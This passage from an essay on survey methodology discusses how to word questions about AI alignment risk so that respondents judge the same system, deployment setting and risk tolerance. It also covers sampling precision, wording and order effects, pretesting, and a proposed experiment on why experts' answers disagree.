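Ratings in words also don't show the size of a change. Suppose "very low" means a risk below 0.1 per cent. A ninefold increase from 0.01 to 0.09 per cent would then leave the rating unchanged, but a further increase to 0.11 per cent would change it. The rating could also change if the company moved the boundary, or began to include a harm it had previously assessed separately.

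Anthropic could distinguish between these explanations by rating Opus 5 again with the September tests, the September definitions and the same assumed use, much as Zhang and colleagues recalculated the 2016 forecasts with their own method. If Opus 5 were still rated "very low", the difference would come from the new model. If it were rated "low", the assessors would have changed their standards or learned something about both models. We can't attribute any of the change to alignment itself from the two ratings alone.

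## Writing questions that state the system, the setting and the risk

An indexed question states the target system, the deployment setting and the risk tolerance, so that everyone who answers it is judging the same case. Turning "How hard is alignment?" into an indexed question takes a few drafts. Each draft should bring it closer to a question that Howard's clairvoyant, who knows every future fact, could answer without asking for clarification.

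### From a vague question to an indexed one

Suppose a researcher is mainly interested in AI systems that could take over alignment research. She starts by naming the system:

> How hard will it be to align an AI system that can plan, run and interpret a month of alignment experiments as well as an experienced researcher could in January 2026?

Now nobody can answer about a chatbot or a superintelligence without misreading her. Like Zhang and colleagues, she fixes the human standard at a date. But one respondent could still imagine a single assistant, and another could imagine 10,000 copies with access to the company's servers. She adds the setting:

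> How hard will it be to align this system if a company runs 100 copies of it for a year with no internet connection, and a person reviews every experiment before it runs?

"Hard" still hides the tolerance, so she replaces the word with a limit:

> Is there less than a 1 in 100 chance that the system will cause a disaster by doing something that neither its developers nor its users intended?

A "disaster" could be a lost month of work or a million deaths. The draft also has no deadline, doesn't say how much safety work to assume, and leaves out the case that worries Bowkis and colleagues, where people trust the system's research and release a dangerous successor. Once she has settled these points, she can drop the limit and ask for the probability itself:

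> Assume that by 2030 a company has an AI system that can plan, run and interpret a month of alignment experiments as well as an experienced researcher could in January 2026. Until then, AI companies do about as much safety work each year as they did in 2026. The company runs 100 copies of the system for one year, with no internet connection. A person reviews every experiment before it runs, and anyone on the team can stop the work. What is the probability that, within five years of the start of that year, an AI system kills at least 1,000 people by doing something that neither its developers nor its users intended? Count only deaths that this system causes, or that a later system causes after the company released it because of this system's research.

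This is the probability form of the question. The capability form fixes the tolerance and asks how capable a system can be before its risk exceeds it:

> Here are three AI systems, from least to most capable.
>
> A. A coding agent that completes half of the software tasks that take a skilled programmer a day.
>
> B. The research system described above.
>
> C. A system far better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work.
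>
> A company runs 100 copies of each for a year, under the conditions described above. Start with A and stop at the first system for which you think the chance of at least 1,000 unintended deaths within five years is 1 in 100 or more. Which system comes just before it? (None / A / B / C, because I would not stop)

The instruction to start with A is for people who don't think risk rises steadily with capability. Somebody might put the risk at 0.5 per cent for A, 3 per cent for B and 0.4 per cent for C, a superintelligence she expects to understand people very well. If the question asked for the most capable system with a risk below 1 in 100, she would choose C, although she thinks B is too dangerous.

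Naming a harm can clarify a question, but it can also change the answer. Pew Research Center's *Writing Survey Questions* describes a poll from January 2003 in which 68 per cent of respondents favoured military action in Iraq. When the question added "even if it meant that U.S. forces might suffer thousands of casualties", 43 per cent did. The casualties were possible under either wording, but fewer people may have thought of them when the question didn't mention them. Survey questions should therefore name the same harm if their answers will be compared.

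The harm should also be one that people can picture. A forecasting tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute defined extinction as a fall in the world's population to about 5,000 people, a loss of 99.99994 per cent. One commenter guessed that many forecasters were instead estimating the chance of losing 99 to 99.99 per cent. He suggested asking about several levels of loss in between.

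### Why ask for a probability

If Clara's estimates from the earlier example are right, readers who accept different levels of risk can each judge the systems without asking her anything else. A reader who would accept a 5 per cent risk can conclude that only the laboratory system, at 1 per cent, is aligned enough. One who would accept 10 per cent can add the same system in wide use, at 8 per cent, and one who would accept only 0.1 per cent can reject both, along with the superintelligence. If Clara had only told the interviewer which systems were below 5 per cent, readers with other tolerances would have learned much less.

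The probability form also separates estimates from values. Two researchers can give the same probability even if one thinks developers have no right to gamble with other people's lives and the other thinks the benefits justify a gamble. The capability form is more useful to a company that has already chosen a risk limit and needs to know when to add safeguards.

The two forms may not give consistent results. In a similar comparison for AI milestones, Zhang and colleagues found that people given a probability and asked for a year gave timelines 57 per cent shorter than people given a year and asked for a probability. Nobody seems to have compared the two forms for capability and risk, but we should expect some effect. A survey that switched forms between years could create another false trend.

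The main disadvantage of the probability form is that people are bad at judging very small probabilities. The Forecasting Research Institute and Morris (2023), in *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, write that people usually treat very unlikely events as impossible, but overestimate their chances when asked to think about them. Surveys ask people to think about such events, so the answers may be too high. Answers may be much lower if respondents first see examples of other rare events, as they were among the college graduates whose estimates differed by a factor of almost a million.

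In the comments under *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, someone from the institute argued that experts would be less affected because most had already formed an opinion. A reader agreed but replied that even if experts' estimates fell by a factor of ten thousand rather than a million, the conclusions would be completely different.

Three methods can make the task easier. Respondents can give odds such as "1 in 2,000" instead of 0.05 per cent. They can first choose a range, such as between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000, and then narrow it down. Or they can say whether the risk is higher or lower than a familiar one, such as the chance of being struck by lightning. The institute proposed such comparisons in 2023, and a commenter suggested the other two methods. Comparisons need particular care because the familiar risk could pull answers towards it.

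Until somebody shows that one of these methods works well, the answers will be most useful to readers who would accept a risk of about 1 per cent or more. Survey answers of "1 in a million" and "1 in 100 million" probably can't show whether a system would meet Russell's standard.

### From 27 questions to three

A survey covering three systems, three settings and three levels of risk tolerance needs 27 yes-or-no questions. If it asks for probabilities instead, it doesn't have to specify the risk tolerance, and nine questions are enough. Nine long questions are still a lot for a busy researcher, so each respondent can answer three chosen at random.

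If 300 respondents each answer three of the nine questions, each question gets 100 answers. Grace and colleagues found standard deviations of about 23 points for similar questions about extinction. At that spread, the average of 100 answers has a margin of error of about 4.5 points either way. If everybody answered all nine questions, the margin would be about 2.6 points, so cutting the questionnaire by two thirds makes the margin about 1.7 times as wide.

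Asking for probabilities also makes the results more precise. If each respondent answered three of the 27 yes-or-no questions, each question would get only about 33 answers, and the share who called a system aligned enough at a given tolerance could be wrong by about 17 percentage points either way. With the probability form, we can count how many of the 100 estimates fall below any tolerance, so the margin of error for that share is at most about 10 points.

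Big surveys already work this way. Grace and colleagues asked each person about only four of 39 tasks that AI might learn to do, and got about 250 estimates per task.

Choosing the three questions completely at random makes it hard to study risk curves. To see how one person's estimate changes with capability, we need her answers for all three systems in the same setting. Only 3 of the 84 possible sets of three questions provide this, so about 11 of the 300 respondents would get one. A better plan is to give half the respondents all three systems in one randomly chosen setting and the other half one randomly chosen system in all three settings. Each question still gets 100 answers, but 150 people give a complete risk curve and 150 show how much the setting matters to them.

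The order of the questions also affects the answers. In a 2008 poll, Pew Research Center found that 88 per cent of people were dissatisfied with the state of the country if they had just rated President Bush, compared with 78 per cent if they hadn't. Someone who has just thought about a superintelligence might give the laboratory system a lower number. Randomising the order spreads this effect evenly over the questions but doesn't remove it. As a check, the researcher can look only at each person's first answer, although that leaves about 33 answers per question.

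### Conditions, labels and words

Some respondents will think the system in the question is unlikely to exist. Suppose a respondent thinks superintelligence has a 10 per cent chance of arriving by 2040 and, if it does, a 30 per cent chance of causing a disaster. If the question tells her to assume it exists, she should answer 30 per cent, but she might answer 3 per cent, her estimate of the chance that it both arrives by then and causes a disaster. Grace and colleagues tried to prevent this by telling people to assume "for the purpose of this question" that high-level machine intelligence would exist at some point. It is safer to ask first how likely the system is and then how dangerous it would be, because respondents can then express their doubt in the first answer.

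The condition stated in a question can also affect the estimate. A respondent who expects superintelligence in 2070, after decades of careful work, has to imagine a reckless race if the question puts it in 2030. Leaving out the date lets her imagine the future she expects, but then two respondents may be judging systems built 40 years apart. A survey that leaves the date open should ask each respondent which date she assumed.

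Respondents who think a system is impossible should be able to say so, since a blank or a zero could mean something else. Grace and colleagues recorded 100 million years when people answered "never" or "infinity" to questions about dates. That worked for their averages, but no number could stand in for the answer of someone who refuses to imagine a superintelligence.

Labels for capability also go out of date. The US Census Bureau regularly asks businesses whether they use AI. *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (Grundy and Breaux, 2026) reports that the Bureau revised its core questions about AI use on 17 November 2025 and started asking about 15 separate business functions. The new questions may well be better, but a change in reported AI use across that date could come from the wording.

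A survey about alignment can reduce this problem by defining systems through tasks and fixing the human standard at a date, as the template does. It should keep asking about the old systems after companies have built them. Grace and colleagues kept every task from their 2016 survey, whether or not they thought AI could now do it. When a more advanced system becomes interesting, the survey should add it to the list rather than rewrite an old definition. Even so, an answer about a system that companies sell partly reflects experience with it, so a fall in estimated risk after release might mean that people had used the system and found it harmless.

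Words for risk can mean different things to different people. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* gives the example of one person who takes "likely" to mean at least a 50 per cent chance and another who takes it to mean at least 75 per cent. Official scales also differ. *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* shows that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change uses "likely" for 66 to 100 per cent, the European Food Safety Authority for 66 to 90 per cent, and NATO for 60 to 90 per cent.

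Publishing a table that defines probability words doesn't help much. According to the food authority's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments*, people interpreted the climate panel's words very inconsistently, and showing them the panel's table only slightly reduced the inconsistency. They also tended to overestimate the low probabilities. Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019) note in *Verbal probabilities* that people often ignore such guidelines. One format they tested puts the range in brackets after the words, as in "very unlikely (05–20%)", so that readers see the two together.

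Most of these scales are also too coarse for the probability of a disaster. They are usually symmetrical, and the highest category on two of them starts at 99 per cent, so the lowest category on those two covers everything below 1 per cent. A risk of 1 in 200 and a risk of 1 in 200 million would get the same word. A survey that needs words for probabilities should use ranges that fall by factors of ten, for example "low (1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100)" and "very low (1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000)", and print the range every time the word appears.

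### Pretest interviews and split samples

Even careful wording can fail in ways its author doesn't notice. Survey researchers look for such failures in cognitive interviews, which test whether a question conveys its intended meaning (Cibelli Hibben and de Jong, *Cognitive Interviewing*, University of Michigan survey guidelines). The interviewer can ask people to think aloud as they answer or use prepared questions called probes. A common probe is "Can you tell me in your own words what this question is asking?" (Duke University, *Tipsheet Cognitive Interviews*, 2024).

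For an indexed question about alignment, the interviewer could also ask:

- What was the system able to do, and does anything like it exist now?
- Who was using it, and what would have happened if it made a mistake?
- How did the 1,000 people die in the scenario you had in mind?
- Did you allow for the chance that nobody builds such a system?

Suppose one respondent in ten skips a sentence and so thinks the system has internet access. Fifteen interviews have a 79 per cent chance (1 − 0.9¹⁵) of including at least one such person, compared with 41 per cent for five interviews. Fifteen interviews are enough to find common misreadings but not to measure how common they are.

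Interviews are also slow and expensive. *An Alternative Approach to Testing Survey Questions* (2024), from the Chicago research organisation NORC, suggests testing wordings on a larger sample, using a survey that is already going out. In this design, called a split-ballot experiment, each random half of the sample sees one version. These tests are often small. In most of Fowler's (2004) examples, about 75 people answered each version. If answers were as spread out as those about extinction, a test of that size could reveal a difference of about 7 points but would usually miss one of 3. Even when a test shows that two wordings get different answers, it may not show which is closer to what the author meant.

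Splitting the sample also lets researchers improve a question while keeping its results comparable with earlier surveys. For example, they could give half of the next AI Impacts survey the old wording about extinction and half a new wording that names a system. Suppose the old wording averages 16 per cent and the new one 12 per cent, and a year later the new wording averages 9 per cent. The old wording would then have averaged 13 per cent if it always gets 4 points more than the new one, or 12 per cent if it always gets a third more. Either way, estimated risk has fallen, and running both wordings again every few years would show whether the gap had changed.

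A survey of people at a public event at Harvard lacked this overlap. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the organisers adapted the extinction question from Grace and colleagues. Before the event, the median answer was in the range from 40 to 60 per cent, whereas the AI researchers' median in 2023 was 5 per cent. Four differences probably contributed to the gap: the audience had chosen to attend an event about AI risk, the organisers had added a note about AI being "unimpeded", people picked a range instead of typing a number, and more than two years had passed. Without the overlap, we cannot calculate how much each contributed.

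The difficulty rating of Russell's problem is harder to link to a new question because respondents choose from "much easier" to "much harder", and no formula converts these answers into probabilities. The half of the sample that gets the old question can therefore only continue the old series, with a margin of error about 40 per cent larger than if everyone had answered it.

### An experiment on the spread of answers

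An experiment could measure how much of the disagreement about alignment would disappear if survey questions stated the system, the setting and the risk. It would randomly divide 900 researchers into three groups.

The vague group answers this question: "Assume that AI companies do about as much safety work each year as they did in 2026. What is the probability that, within five years of its first use, an advanced AI system kills at least 1,000 people by doing something that neither its developers nor its users intended?" It has the same harm, period length and assumed safety work as the indexed questions, but doesn't specify the system or setting. Respondents then describe in their own words the system and setting they had in mind. They shouldn't choose from a list, because a list suggests answers. When Pew asked voters in 2008 what mattered most to them, 58 per cent chose the economy from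 a list, but only 35 per cent named it without one.

The indexed group answers three of the nine questions. The padded group gets the vague question plus enough extra text to match the length of an indexed question. The extra text names no system or setting, and might give background on how AI companies raise money. This tests whether a question's length alone makes people more careful.

The main result is the share of the vague group's variance that indexing removes:

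share removed = 1 − (average variance within the indexed questions) / (variance of the vague answers).

The average should weight each case by how many people in the vague group had it in mind. Suppose the vague answers have a standard deviation of 23 points, so their variance is 529. Of the vague group, 25 per cent imagined a laboratory, 25 per cent imagined wide use and 50 per cent imagined a superintelligence. If the indexed answers for these cases have standard deviations of 5, 12 and 22 points, their average variance is

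0.25 × 25 + 0.25 × 144 + 0.5 × 484 ≈ 284,

and the share removed is 1 − 284/529, or about 46 per cent. The differences between the cases' averages should account for the missing 245. If they account for much less, something else made the vague answers more spread out.

Answers to the laboratory question may also be close together only because they are all small. Estimates of 1 and 4 per cent differ by three points and estimates of 10 and 40 per cent differ by 30, but in both pairs one estimate is four times the other. The researchers should therefore repeat the calculation with the logarithm of the odds, which gives similar differences for the two pairs.

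| Result | What it would suggest |
|---|---|
| Spread falls a lot, and the averages differ between cases | Many people had seemed to disagree because they were judging different systems |
| Spread hardly changes, but the averages differ between cases | People read the conditions, and most of the vague group had similar systems in mind |
| Neither the spread nor the averages change much | People ignored the conditions, or think they make little difference |
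| Spread grows | The vague wording had hidden disagreement, perhaps because people gave a standard answer |
| Spread falls as much in the padded group | People answer longer questions differently, whatever the extra text says |

Pretest interviews would help to interpret the third row, since people who ignored the conditions usually can't repeat them. The experiment could detect a large change but not a small one. With 100 answers per question, the estimated standard deviation could be wrong by about 14 per cent either way, and by more if a few people give very high numbers.

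Precise questions are unlikely to remove the spread in people's answers. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes a 2025 survey in which experts estimated the chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of a set of famous mathematics problems, by 2040. A quarter of the experts gave it an 81 per cent chance and another quarter only 30 per cent, though everyone knew what the problems were. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that four months of discussion in the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament did little to change either side's opinion, even though participants had an incentive to share their best arguments.

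People with the most extreme opinions may disagree however a question is worded. Field notes that the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 99 per cent, while Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, considers it effectively zero. An indexed survey could at least show whether they also disagree about a coding agent. The experiment should also ask how familiar respondents are with ideas from AI safety, because Field found a link between familiarity and worry.

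### Objections to indexed questions

A common objection to precise questions is that fewer people will answer them. The reader who asked CaML for more detail in its polls expected this, but said he would put very little weight on results from the existing format and didn't trust forecasts made in a few minutes.

Other surveys give mixed evidence on whether detailed questions put people off. Of the 524 respondents to the 2019 survey by Zhang and colleagues, 214 didn't answer the forecasting questions, although a technical error had left some questions out of part of the survey. In the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, which used many definitions and probabilities, 95 per cent of responses counted as finished. Grace and colleagues offered each person 50 dollars, after a pilot in which paid invitations got a much higher response than unpaid ones. Three indexed questions contain about 400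 words, which take roughly two minutes to read, and describing the shared conditions only once can shorten them.

Who drops out of a survey matters more than how many do. If people who find superintelligence silly give up halfway, the remaining answers will make the field look more worried than it is. Researchers can check for this by opening with a short general question, then comparing the answers of people who finished the survey with those of people who left. If the answers are similar, the dropouts probably haven't distorted the other results very much.

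Critics may also say that asking for a probability suggests precision nobody has. This is a good objection to very small numbers. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, argue that an expert who calculates a risk is really giving the risk on the assumption that her argument is sound. The total risk is

P(harm) = P(harm if sound) × P(sound) + P(harm if flawed) × P(flawed).

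Suppose a respondent calculates that a laboratory system has a 1 in 100 million chance of causing the harm. She also thinks there is a 1 in 100 chance that she has made a mistake, in which case the risk would be 1 in 100. The total risk is then about 1 in 10,000, which is 10,000 times her calculated figure and comes almost entirely from the possible mistake. Ord and colleagues use the published estimates of the risk from the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator, to show how serious this problem can be. Surveys should therefore ask people who give extremely small numbers how likely they think it is that their reasoning is wrong.

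The objection is a weaker argument for asking the vague question. Someone who answers "hard" is just as uncertain as someone who answers "about 10 per cent", and readers have less idea what she means. The survey can also capture respondents' uncertainty by asking for the lowest and highest probabilities they consider reasonable. An answer of "between 1 and 40 per cent" would be informative, because it would show that the respondent doesn't know enough to tell a safe system from a dangerous one.

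A student deciding whether to work on alignment, or a donor deciding whether to fund it, acts on a general sense of how worried to be, not on nine separate numbers. This is the best argument against relying only on indexed questions. Martin makes a version of it in arguing for a single scale, on the grounds that people's opinions on its parts tend to go together. A survey that dropped the general question would lose a useful measure of what researchers may do next.

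A survey can keep the general question and ask it first, since people often leave what they have just discussed out of a more general answer. The indexed answers can then help explain the general one. Suppose a respondent gives a 30 per cent chance that AI will cause a disaster by 2040. She thinks each kind of system in the indexed questions is fairly likely to exist by then, but the risks she gives for all of them add up to only 6 per cent. Together, her answers show that much of her worry must come from something the nine questions left out, such as governments using obedient AI systems in a war. Better alignment methods would do little about that.
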